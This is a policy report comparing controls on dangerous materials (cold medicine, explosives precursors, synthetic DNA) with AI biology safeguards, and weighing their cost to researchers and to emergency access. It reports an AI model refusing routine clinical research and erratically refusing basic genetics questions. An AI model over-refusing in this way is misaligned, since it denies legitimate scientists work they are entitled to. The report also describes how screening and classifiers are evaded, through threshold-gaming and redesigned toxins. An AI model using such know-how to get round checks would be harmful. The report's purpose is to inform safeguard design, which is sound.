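Police also lost a source of leads when the software began to block sales. Tennessee and Indiana had earlier used systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them, which gave officers a list of suspects and sometimes grounds for a search warrant. Officers told GAO that under the new system, people who diverted the medicine no longer stood out and investigations took longer. An AI developer can partly avoid this trade-off by recording the requests it refuses. But users who learn where the limit is may stop just short of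 it, as the buyers did.

The records were more useful when police already had a suspect. Officers in Tennessee set an alert on a person they had linked to the drug trade. When that person next bought pseudoephedrine, the officers investigated and found that the medicine had gone to a producer in Mississippi.

### Stricter rules and an earlier shortage

Mississippi began to require a doctor's prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2010. In *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) estimated what would have happened without the law. They built a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of other places that had similar numbers of methamphetamine laboratories beforehand. Over two years, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic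 one. They applied the same method to the District of Columbia and every other state except Oregon, which already required prescriptions, and found no effect as large.

The exact figure depends on the synthetic state used for comparison. The District of Columbia made up 27% of it, although a city is an odd stand-in for rural Mississippi. But the drop was so large that a different comparison would probably still show a substantial effect. Methamphetamine's price again didn't change. Cunningham and colleagues had expected it to rise if the drug became scarce, because users keep buying even when it costs more.

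Only one intervention in these studies made the drug scarce, and it acted further up the supply chain. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a government operation against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in mid-1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially. The price returned to its earlier level within about four months, and the other measures had mostly recovered within eighteen months.

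Police now find far fewer methamphetamine laboratories in the United States. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* attributes this partly to US producers being unable to keep up with industrial-scale production in Mexico. Producers there switched to less restricted ingredients, and methamphetamine in the United States now averages about 95% purity.

Pushing amateurs out of production did little to reduce drug use, which is discouraging for AI developers, but it could do much more to prevent attacks. Drug users didn't care who made the drug, and other suppliers completely replaced the small laboratories. A lone attacker who can't make a weapon has no comparable market in finished weapons to turn to. Having fewer small laboratories was also a benefit in itself, because they caused explosions and produced toxic waste.

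### Europe's rules on explosives precursors

Since 2014, the European Union has restricted public access to certain chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Under the current regulation, which took effect in February 2021, members of the public can buy the restricted products only if their country issues licences and grants them one. The authorities consider the applicant's need for the chemical and any criminal record. Business customers must show identification and explain their trade. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

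The original rules also let countries allow some sales without a licence if the seller checked the buyer's identity and registered the sale. The 2019 revision removed that option, so European legislators evidently thought a record was not enough without prior permission. They concluded that the earlier rules had helped reduce the threat but needed strengthening.

That conclusion came from an official review that drew on the experience of governments and businesses. The review didn't include an estimate like the one Dobkin and colleagues produced for pseudoephedrine. Such an estimate would be difficult because bomb attacks are too rare for comparisons between countries to show much, and police and intelligence work changed over the same years. The number of reported suspicious purchases is a poor substitute because it rises both when more people try to buy the chemicals and when shop staff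 become more alert.

The rules have helped police in individual cases. In 2015, staff at a German hardware shop reported a couple who had bought an unusual amount of a chemical and given false details. Police put them under surveillance and then found a pipe bomb in their home. A court later convicted the man of weapons and explosives offences but couldn't establish that he had planned an attack. Early intervention made his intention hard to prove, and the same is likely to happen when an AI developer reports someone at the planning stage.

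Other attackers were not stopped. Before the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, the bomber and his brother got some of their chemicals through other people's online accounts. This resembled the pooled purchases of cold medicine but involved far fewer people. The man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, before the EU rules existed, had registered a farm business, which made his purchases of farm supplies look normal. Norway's security service had received his name on a list of a foreign chemical supplier's customers but didn't follow it up before the attack.

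An AI developer could make the same mistake as the sellers in Norway by assuming that proof of a business also shows what the business is for. The failure to pursue the flag also resembles OpenAI's experience with Tumbler Ridge.

### How closely materials resemble AI answers

These regimes differ from AI safeguards in several ways that affect how much developers can learn from them.

| | Dangerous materials | Answers from an AI model |
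|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Often depend on a limited number of suppliers | One model can answer any number of people |
| Counting | Missing stock may show up in an inventory | Nothing goes missing when someone copies an answer |
| Speed | An order takes time to ship and can be stopped | The user has the answer within seconds or minutes |
| Recall | Police can seize and destroy stock | Copies may remain anywhere |
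| Content of the record | Usually who bought or handled what, and when | The user's own questions, and often a stated purpose |

The 1995 operation benefited from having only a few major suppliers, because pseudoephedrine and similar ingredients take a complex industrial process to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the few companies that can train the most capable models. While those companies keep their weights private, a restriction can affect everyone at once. After one of them publishes comparable weights, there is no supplier left for access controls to target. Even with a physical ingredient, the 1995 shortage lasted only months before producers adapted.

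Counting stock is less effective for pathogens than for most materials because a pathogen, like digital information, can be copied. Investigators in the anthrax case couldn't rely on missing stock, so they had to work out who could have made a copy. This makes the case more useful to AI developers than a theft of explosives would be.

The speed of an AI answer is harder to compensate for. A pharmacist or chemical seller can refuse before the customer leaves with anything, and a seller who ships goods may have days to reconsider. Shop staff in Germany, for example, had time to find the couple's behaviour strange. An AI developer has to decide almost immediately whether to allow an answer, usually with software and no human judgement.

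AI developers have one clear advantage, which is that their records of conversations can show what a user is trying to make and which step has gone wrong. A pharmacy's log contains the customer's name and the amount of medicine, and the door log at Fort Detrick showed only that Ivins had gone in. An AI log is therefore probably better than a sales log at revealing a user's purpose, provided the user describes the project honestly, but it is worse at showing whether anything happened in the physical world.

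Several lessons hold despite these differences. Records work better when different sellers can combine them, since a person who buys from five shops looks ordinary to each of them. Identity checks are only as reliable as the identities people present. Records need to last long enough for an investigation to begin, and somebody has to act on a warning. The Federal Select Agent Program at least measures how quickly it reports on inspections. It issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. AI developers could publish a similar figure for how long their reviewers take to deal with a serious flag.

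The evidence also suggests that developers should set modest goals. Sales limits temporarily made it harder for amateurs to produce a drug but did little to stop organised producers. A biology filter that stopped most novices for a year or two would achieve about as much, and would be useful if those novices had no other supplier.

### Checks on people who order DNA

Someone with a dangerous answer from an AI model still needs physical materials, and a seller can check the buyer. The seller can do this even when no AI developer has a record of the buyer, because the buyer used an open-weight model or learned from a textbook.

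Many companies that make synthetic DNA check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist looks at what the DNA does, who wants it and whether their institution has a plausible reason to order it. The company can hold the order while it asks questions. Its reviewer knows exactly what the customer wants to make, whereas an AI developer's reviewer may have only an ambiguous question about a virus to go on.

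The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the gain from a second check. Suppose 100 attackers each need synthetic DNA. Seventy use hosted AI models, and 30 use open-weight models that leave no log. The hosted models' developers detect 40% of their 70, or 28 people. If DNA companies independently catch half of the remaining 72, they stop another 36, for a total of 64. Fifteen of those 36 used open-weight models, so no improvement in the AI developers' logs would have revealed them.

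The checks by AI developers and DNA companies are not fully independent, because an insider with a real vaccine project could pass both. Some projects also need no synthetic DNA, and many chemicals have enough ordinary uses that a seller has little reason to suspect a buyer.

Existing DNA screening also has serious gaps. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. Several software makers then updated their products, and the updated software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins that were likely to work. Assuming that sellers catch half of attackers may therefore be too generous for companies with weak screening.

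Some of these gaps resemble the ones in the pharmacy system, and similar remedies might help. Companies could more easily notice a customer who splits an order among them if they compared suspicious orders through a shared system. They would have to protect their customers' trade secrets, perhaps by sharing coded fingerprints of sequences instead of the sequences. False identities would still be a problem, but a buyer of DNA also needs a believable laboratory and a delivery address, which are harder to fake repeatedly than an identity card at a pharmacy counter.

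## What the safeguards cost legitimate research

Safeguards can slow honest researchers down, deny them good answers and reduce their privacy, and they shut some researchers out altogether. Hardly anyone has measured these effects. The best-documented case is the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic made very broad in June 2026 and narrowed two months later.

### How Anthropic moved the boundary

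At launch, Anthropic passed questions on restricted topics to Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, and later to Opus 5. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned about the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months for users in every field.

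Anthropic describes biology requests as lying on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls the safety margin, sit next to the clearly harmless ones, and dual-use research sits between the safety margin and the clearly harmful requests. The classifier draws a boundary across this line, and any request on the harmful side goes to the weaker model. In June, the boundary was far toward the harmless end. On 7 August, Anthropic moved it closer to dual-use research but kept some of the safety margin.

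To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then prepared new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier and tested it.

A developer can reduce false positives by teaching a classifier to make finer distinctions, which needn't increase the number of dangerous requests that get through. It can also make the classifier more lenient, which probably will. Anthropic describes its update as making finer distinctions, but either change could produce the 85% fall in fallbacks that it published. The invented numbers below show why.

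| | Harmless requests rerouted | Dangerous requests rerouted | Dangerous requests missed | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 9,980 | 20 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Update that is equally safe | 1,480 | 20 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Update that is less safe | 1,495 | 5 | 15 | 1,500 |

Both updates cut fallbacks by 85%, because dangerous requests are too rare to affect the total much. To tell the updates apart, a developer has to run the old and new classifiers on the same hazardous requests, including some written to fool them, and count how many each one misses. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no miss rate.

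The average also doesn't show who benefited. Suppose patients and students caused 90 of every 100 fallbacks and virologists caused the other 10. If the update removed 85 of the first group's fallbacks and none of the virologists', the virologists would notice no improvement, and their share of fallbacks would rise from 10% to two-thirds. Something like this probably happened, since Anthropic deliberately kept the filter on virology, toxicology and molecular design. On 27 August, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only its Opus models for now.

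### What researchers report

Within a month, the Opus models had become a less dependable alternative. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post from 24 September, describes a small comparison of six leading models. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked them to research a way to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that the microbes are easier to identify. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and displayed a notice that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable.

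The other five models answered in 3 to 27 minutes. Quick scored the answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% and the answer from the older Opus 5 at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15. Quick wrote the question and graded the answers himself, and one question isn't enough to rank the models. But the test shows that an ordinary clinical research task could trigger the filter on a model that biologists were supposed to fall back on.

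The blog also describes Claude's filter as erratic. In one week, an Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence, yet freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Researchers can plan around a clear rule against virology more easily than around an unpredictable filter.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5's over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had tried to address customer feedback on subjects including safeguards, price and data retention.

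These complaints show that false positives happened, but not how often. Users annoyed by a refusal are more likely to write blog posts than users whose questions were answered. Biologists who stopped using a model may also disappear from its usage figures, so a developer could mistake their departure for an improvement. A representative survey could ask biologists, including those who have stopped using the model, how many of their last twenty work requests it refused and what they did next.

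The closest thing to such a survey is *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, but it addresses a different question. The AI research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for it about delegating work to AI. According to Ai2, scientists need to understand which methods an agent used, which files it opened and whether they can reproduce the results. A fallback complicates this, because part of the work then comes from another model.

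### When the model changes during a task

Suppose Ruth Doyle asks an agent to compare 200 published experiments. Fable reads the first 120, a classifier flags something in the next paper, and Opus takes over. If Opus extracts the data slightly differently, Doyle may see a difference between the early and late papers caused by the change of model. A colleague who words the same request differently may trigger the switch at a different paper, or not at all.

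Even a low rate of fallbacks can affect many long tasks. If each step independently has a probability f of triggering one, the chance that a task of n steps finishes entirely on the original model is:

(1 − f)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of moving the researcher to another model, only 37% of 100-step tasks finish on one model. Reducing that chance by 85%, to 0.15%, raises the share to 86%. Researchers also lose most from being moved during long tasks, since Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with task length and complexity.

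The software vendor IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses. This is sensible, but the repeat may trigger the same fallback. Recording the model's name may not be enough, because BioTIER found that safeguards could change while the name stayed the same. Developers could help by letting users choose to have a task stop when a fallback occurs, so that scientists don't get a result from two models unless they want to.

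Evidence about the various burdens differs a great deal in quality.

| Burden | What people have observed | What remains a prediction or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | Anthropic's 85% reduction, and individual complaints | The share of honest professional requests that models refuse |
| Waiting for access | Anthropic announced the first participants in its life-sciences programme 11 weeks after Fable 5's launch | How long a typical application takes |
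| Loss of reproducibility | Models change during tasks, and some sessions stop | How often this alters a scientific conclusion |
| Cost of running access checks | Small organisations report hosting costs and legal fees | Whether the cost would stop academic groups from sharing tools |
| Self-censorship | One interviewee's concern about identifying users | How many scientists avoid a question or a tool |

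In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) expects the cost of controlling access to be prohibitive for the academic groups that commonly build these tools, and says that controls would also make it harder for other developers to improve them. Controlling access can also conflict with the rules of most scientific journals and many funders, which require authors to make their data and tools openly available. Several people told Carter and Butchello that they had needed to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

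### Critics of the restrictions

An anonymous biologist argues in cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that nobody has justified the restrictions. The biologist writes that all technology is dual-use, so a company that wants special limits on AI has to show that the balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Anthropic relies on tests whose questions and answers outsiders can't inspect. The biologist inspected BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis that Anthropic did release, and reports several errors, including a problem that asks which human organ some data came from when the genes are from a mouse.

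Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and tests for AI developers, sponsored the post, which also draws on essays by the company's founders. The biologist wrote in June, so the complaint that Fable 5 blocked questions about health and coursework is now partly out of date. Errors in one public test are also only indirect evidence about the private ones, as the biologist partly concedes. But the complaint about secrecy is fair. Anthropic replied in August that its assessments show Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift, but those are the assessments the biologist wants to see. Publishing them in full might be dangerous, but Anthropic could let independent biologists examine them in confidence and publish their verdict.

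The biologist also argues, less convincingly, that a cleverer model won't suddenly make someone capable of mass murder, because slow experiments, not a shortage of reasoning, hold biology back. If that is right, withholding the model shouldn't slow medical research much either, yet the biologist ends the post by saying that frontier models could save millions of lives. AI reasoning may help some kinds of work far more than others, in which case critics and developers need to discuss particular tasks, such as protein design, instead of biology as a whole.

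Rivera's narrower objection is that security experts haven't clearly described who might misuse specialised design tools and how, so developers can't tell which tools need controls or whom to admit. Rivera concludes that managed access is probably not the right measure for the tools of 2025, but expects that more advanced ones could soon need stricter controls. That qualification matters more now because, as The Next Web noted, scientists had used AI to design working viruses by August 2026.

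Anthropic's main defence is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so preventing it may be worth many small inconveniences. That depends on how much risk a filter removes and how much it delays medicine. The experts in the forecasting study thought more capable AI could add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 1,200 expected deaths a year. By a rough calculation, a filter that removed a tenth of that increase would prevent 120 of those deaths. A five-week delay to a medicine that saves 1,200 lives a year would cause about as many. Slightly different assumptions could make the filter look essential or harmful, and nobody has measured the delay to medicine any better than the risk.

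When other models can answer the same question, a refusal does less harm to research but also provides less protection. Quick could get his answer from DeepSeek for five cents, so the refusal hindered him little and would have hindered an attacker no more. Restrictions hinder researchers most, and can protect the public most, when the restricted model is much better than anything else available. A strict filter on a routine question is therefore hard to defend, even for someone who takes the catastrophic risk seriously.

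### Who passes the checks

Suppose Doyle applies for access on the same day as Grace Auma, a fictional virologist who has left a government institute in Uganda to start a diagnostics company with three colleagues. They are equally honest and skilled. Doyle has a university email address, recent publications and a grant. Auma's company has a new website and no grants, and she has attended few international conferences because she couldn't afford to. A reviewer who goes by this evidence will approve Doyle first.

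Carter and Butchello heard this concern in their interviews, and conclude that measures of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer, unconventional or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria. One wanted a person to evaluate what applicants provide, because automated checks would not be enough. Under the framework, Auma could explain her affiliation in her own words, but this helps only if somebody reads the explanation and is willing to trust it.

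The interviews reveal a plausible bias but don't measure it. A developer that published only its overall error rate could also hide the bias. Suppose 90% of honest applicants come from established institutions. If reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of those applicants and 30% of the rest, the overall error rate is only 4.8%. Developers would need to publish refusals by type of institution and by country for outsiders to notice the bias.

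Nationality can matter before a reviewer considers any of this. When the US government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 in June, the more than 100 organisations on the list were all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). A better application would not have put Auma on that list.

Anthropic's support for scientists has a similar but milder limit. Only a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, can register for its free and discounted subscriptions, and the group must belong to an academic or non-profit institution. The investigator can then add other lab members. Auma's company wouldn't qualify. She could apply for the credits Anthropic offers to any researcher, up to $50,000 per project, but these pay for use of a model and don't remove its biology filter.

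Carter and Butchello argue, however, that controlled access through a hosted tool can reach more people than an open download. Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs powerful computers and the skill to run the model. A hosted tool supplies the computers and can make the model easier to use. Several interviewees cited Galaxy, a service that gives biologists access to data-analysis tools, as an example. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

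This is a good argument for specialised tools that would otherwise be available only as a difficult download. Auma might get far more from a free hosted version than from files she can't run. The argument is weaker for Mythos. Anthropic doesn't offer the weights to anyone and already hosts Fable for the public, so limiting Mythos to vetted organisations doesn't bring in new users. Hosting widens access only if users can afford it, which is why one participant in the project wanted free or low-cost access for all legitimate users. A scientist who needs to examine how a tool reached its answer may still need the whole model.

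Some interviewees thought that international scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by a US national laboratory or another part of the US government. Such a platform could lose users who don't trust it, even if it had excellent computers and careful reviewers.

### The effect of being watched

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being observed. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves to a platform because their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. This is thin evidence, and it concerns giving a name more than having conversations logged. But scientists could have reason to fear this even if the host does nothing wrong, because a government could demand the list of users or a thief could publish it.

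Chilling effects are also hard to detect in the developer's records, because questions that researchers decide not to ask don't appear there. A developer could measure how much approved biologists use a model before and after a change in logging policy, and compare them with users whose policy didn't change. It would also need to interview people who stopped using the model, since they might have left because of price or a better competitor.

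Some scientists have more ordinary reasons for secrecy. Doyle may worry that another group will publish first, or that disclosure will spoil a patent application. A small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies controls access to its data mainly for this reason. It usually gives scientists who produce new datasets time to publish or file provisional patents before the data become open. Many scientists therefore welcome access controls that protect their own work.

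Trusted access can expose that work twice, first in the application, which may require a description of the project, and then in the logs, which may contain the project itself. Under Anthropic's retention rules, biologists who use Mythos have fewer privacy options than businesses that use Fable, although the biologists' conversations are more likely to contain valuable unpublished biology. A developer could reduce the exposure by asking only for the detail it needs to judge the risk. It could also keep application files away from staff who develop its own scientific products, and tell users when a reviewer has read their conversations, unless telling them would endanger an investigation.

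### Remedies for researchers who are wrongly refused

A narrower classifier is the best remedy for a student with a coursework question, because it works immediately and requires no application. It would have helped Quick too, because removing human DNA from a patient's sample is routine clinical work. But the developer should publish how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses.

A researcher with dual-use questions needs access under different safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. A developer that offers several models this way could admit less familiar applicants sooner. It could approve Auma for a weaker model while it checks whether to give her the strongest one, which would be much better for her than waiting months for an answer.

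Institutional sponsorship could help with the decision. Carter and Butchello suggest that platforms could treat membership, collaboration or sponsorship within existing communities, such as scientists who share a funder or a research goal, as evidence of legitimacy. If a vaccine charity already works with Auma's company, it could vouch for her and make up for her lack of a famous employer. But a scientist with no such contacts would gain nothing, and a sponsor held liable for a member's misconduct might support only people it considered completely safe.

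A portable credential would let a scientist prove their identity and affiliation once and use that proof with several developers. This would help people who move between tools and small developers that can't afford their own checks. It would also spread mistakes, because a wrongful refusal could exclude someone from every participating service and a stolen credential could admit an impostor to all of them. The credential should therefore establish only who someone is and where they work, and each developer should decide separately whether a project justifies access. The issuer also needs a way to cancel a credential quickly.

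Appeals can correct the errors that remain. In the early years of US checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens, appeals reversed about 13% of all refusals, and some of the 107 people who didn't appeal may also have had a good case. An AI developer should give refused applicants a reason specific enough to answer, such as "we could not confirm your employer", while leaving out details that would help an impostor. A different reviewer should decide the appeal. An appeal that takes a week is of little use for a single blocked question, so users also need a simple way to report a false positive. A person should check a sample of these reports before the developer retrains its classifier on them.

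Developers could publish their decision times, which would make delays visible and cost little. The median alone isn't enough, because half the applicants could receive an answer within three days while one in ten waited two months. Those left waiting would probably include many people like Auma, whose applications take longer to check. A developer could publish the time within which it decides 90% of applications, broken down by region and type of institution. It could also count applications that are still open, so that it can't improve the figure by leaving difficult cases undecided.

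## Access in an emergency

In an emergency, even a fair application process can be too slow. A doctor treating a poisoned patient, a poison centre or a fire crew at a chemical spill needs an answer within minutes, usually to a single question. A team investigating an outbreak may need weeks of access to AI capabilities that developers withhold from the public.

### Answers within minutes

Emergency crews mostly need to know what a substance does to the body, how to treat it and how to protect themselves. They can learn all of this without learning how to make anything, so a public model should be able to answer most of their questions.

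Tests of older models suggest that they are accurate enough to be useful. West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five emergencies, including an opioid overdose, three times each. On a scale from 0 to 2, both models scored 2 for diagnosis and for triage (judging how urgent a case is). For first-aid advice, Claude scored 2 and GPT-4o scored 1.5. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology*, ChatGPT's explanations of poisoning for patients were often indistinguishable from those of clinical toxicologists. The review also warns that people who report a poisoning may not know the dose, the time or even the substance, and a model can't make up for the missing information.

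Models may do worse on unusual poisons. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for poisoned patients written by physicians with those written by two models, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. DeepSeek did about as well as the physicians on pesticides and biological toxins, such as wasp venom, but ChatGPT did significantly worse. A crew that gets a confident answer about a rare chemical should still call a poison centre.

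These tests measured the quality of the answers, not whether a safety filter would have blocked them. Anthropic kept Fable 5's filter on toxicology questions in August, so some urgent questions probably still go to a weaker model. That does little harm if the weaker model answers correctly, whereas a refusal delays the crew. An emergency button wouldn't help much, because a paramedic can't stop to justify a request. It would be better to train the filter to recognise questions about treatment and to test it regularly on real questions from poison centres.

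### Abilities needed for weeks

An outbreak team can use a public model for much of its work, such as summarising case reports, estimating how fast a disease is spreading and drafting advice for hospitals. The team is more likely to need restricted access when it studies the pathogen itself or designs tests and treatments, because Anthropic's public filter covers virology and molecular design.

The filter may get in a laboratory's way from the first day of an unexplained outbreak. Opus 5.5 refused to help Joshua Quick remove human DNA from patients' samples, a task that a laboratory might face that early. A more precise filter would therefore remove some of a response team's difficulties. For the rest, a developer could vet the team before an emergency, or let it override the restriction and review the case afterwards. A government could also suspend the rules for a limited time.

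### Clearance in advance

OpenAI launched its Rosalind Biodefense programme on 29 May 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two tracks. In the first, the company pays for outside developers to use its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to build tools for work such as detecting outbreaks early. In the second, selected US government and allied organisations with approved public health or biodefence missions use the model themselves. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, is exploring how AI can help it design and evaluate possible treatments and vaccines.

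OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the vaccine funder, which aims to be able to develop a vaccine against a new epidemic threat within 100 days. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reports that CEPI's work with the model included the outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared that outbreak an emergency 12 days before the launch, and no licensed vaccine exists for the strain. This is the closest any of these programmes has come to a real test of emergency access. But OpenAI hasn't said when CEPI asked for access, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it decided. Any reviewer would also recognise CEPI, so the case doesn't show how a less familiar applicant would fare.

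A less famous applicant would use the form in OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and contacts applicants who qualify, but doesn't promise a decision by any date. The form asks what the team plans to do, when and where, how it will share its results and what it could achieve with different amounts of funding. These questions are much easier to answer about a planned project than about an illness the team doesn't yet understand.

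In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI reserves the ability to narrow or revoke access "as circumstances change." It doesn't describe how it would widen access quickly if an emergency called for it.

Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes an AI platform that CEPI is planning to support vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to applying for regulatory approval. Users would face stricter verification as the data and tools became riskier. CEPI wants responsible users worldwide to have access, especially during outbreaks, and plans to set clear, objective criteria for each level of access beforehand. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about whom to trust should consider local context, and that the people overseeing those decisions should be representative and trusted.

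The same tiers will protect patients' data, companies' designs and data covered by international agreements. A scientist could pass the biosecurity check and still have to wait for a lawyer to agree a licence, unless CEPI also arranges those permissions in advance. CEPI is still defining its criteria and has only just begun to build the platform, so nobody can yet say how well it would work in an outbreak.

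Advance clearance lets a reviewer spend weeks on a difficult case without delaying the response to an outbreak. But an outbreak may not begin near a laboratory that has applied. Clearance also goes out of date as staff leave, and an account that nobody uses between outbreaks is a good target for thieves. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025), a paper on data security, describes a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used an account with powerful permanent permissions. It recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions until several people approve a temporary request. An AI developer could similarly verify outbreak teams beforehand but turn on the restricted abilities only when a team needs them.

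### Breaking the glass

Hospitals have decades of experience with emergency overrides. Their software may stop a doctor from opening the records of a patient who isn't assigned to that doctor, but an unconscious patient may need treatment before an administrator can grant access. Many systems therefore let staff open the record at once if they state a reason, and the software logs what they do. Hospitals call this "break-the-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. Røstad argues in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that staff need such a bypass because care is too unpredictable for strict rules.

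Staff may start to use an emergency override every day. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined a hospital's access logs and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that 12,298 staff in Norway, about 45% of all users, had used self-authorisation, a form of override, to open the records of about half of 100,000 patients.

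Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and staff often gave standard or uninformative reasons. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated a large hospital and similarly found that checking every override was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one US health system recorded over 4 million accesses of all kinds to patient records in a week. At one minute each, reviewing them would take nearly 1,700 people working full time. The paper proposes software that looks for an ordinary explanation for each access, such as the patient's appointment with the doctor who opened the record, so that people examine only the unexplained ones. An AI developer could similarly check an outbreak team's requests against the emergency the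 team reported.

Australia's experience shows that a small number of overrides doesn't guarantee a proper review. In My Health Record, the country's national health record system, patients can restrict access, and doctors can override the restrictions if someone's life, health or safety is seriously threatened. Australia's national audit office, ANAO, found that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, which was still only about 0.1% of all accesses. The patient had set restrictions in just 8.2% of cases, so in the rest staff used the emergency power when there were no restrictions to override.

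The agency running the system asked for a written explanation of every override. Some organisations never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. At the time of the audit, the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 300 doctors' clinics and pharmacies that had all used the override in 2022. The OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports that 65% of those who answered the question said they hadn't used it that year. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The law requires organisations to report possible misuse to both the agency and the regulator, but of the sixteen that had noticed any, only six said they had told the agency and five the regulator.

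Staff across Australia used the override 6,557 times that year. If each case took 20 minutes to review, checking them all would take a little more than one full-time job, so the workload can't explain why so few people checked. More likely, the people who used the override didn't consider it anything special. Sixty-five organisations said they had used it with the patient's consent, and the regulator had to remind them that a patient forgetting their access code isn't an emergency.

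Once an override becomes routine, a reviewer has to find the few dishonest uses among thousands made for convenience, and an honest user has no reason to hesitate before using it. One remedy is to make the override necessary less often. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises health systems to put this extra barrier on an employee's own medical record only if the employee asks for it, rather than on all employees' records. If an AI developer's filter blocked routine clinical work, honest users would declare emergencies to get around it, and overrides would become routine there too.

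Another remedy is to limit what an emergency override releases. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design in which the system verifies evidence of an emergency, then opens only the smallest set of records relevant to it and logs the override for audit. An AI system built this way might help an outbreak team with diagnostic tests but not with every restricted subject. Messaging the user soon afterward could also help, since an email the same night nearly stopped repeat violations in the hospital trial.

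A hospital employs the people who can override its limits on access to patient records, so it knows whom to question afterward. The harm is also usually limited to the privacy of the patients whose records they open. An AI developer that gave strangers the same power might not know who they were, and the answers they got could endanger many people. An override is therefore much safer for users whose identity the developer has already verified and who need only a higher access tier than they currently have.

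### Suspending the rules for a limited time

The US rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the government's list, allow exemptions during public health emergencies in the United States or abroad. Under section 73.5(e) of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, the Secretary of Health and Human Services may temporarily exempt a person or organisation if they could not otherwise join the response in time. The exemption lasts up to 30 days, and the Secretary can extend it once for another 30. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, contains a parallel exemption for agricultural emergencies with the same limits.

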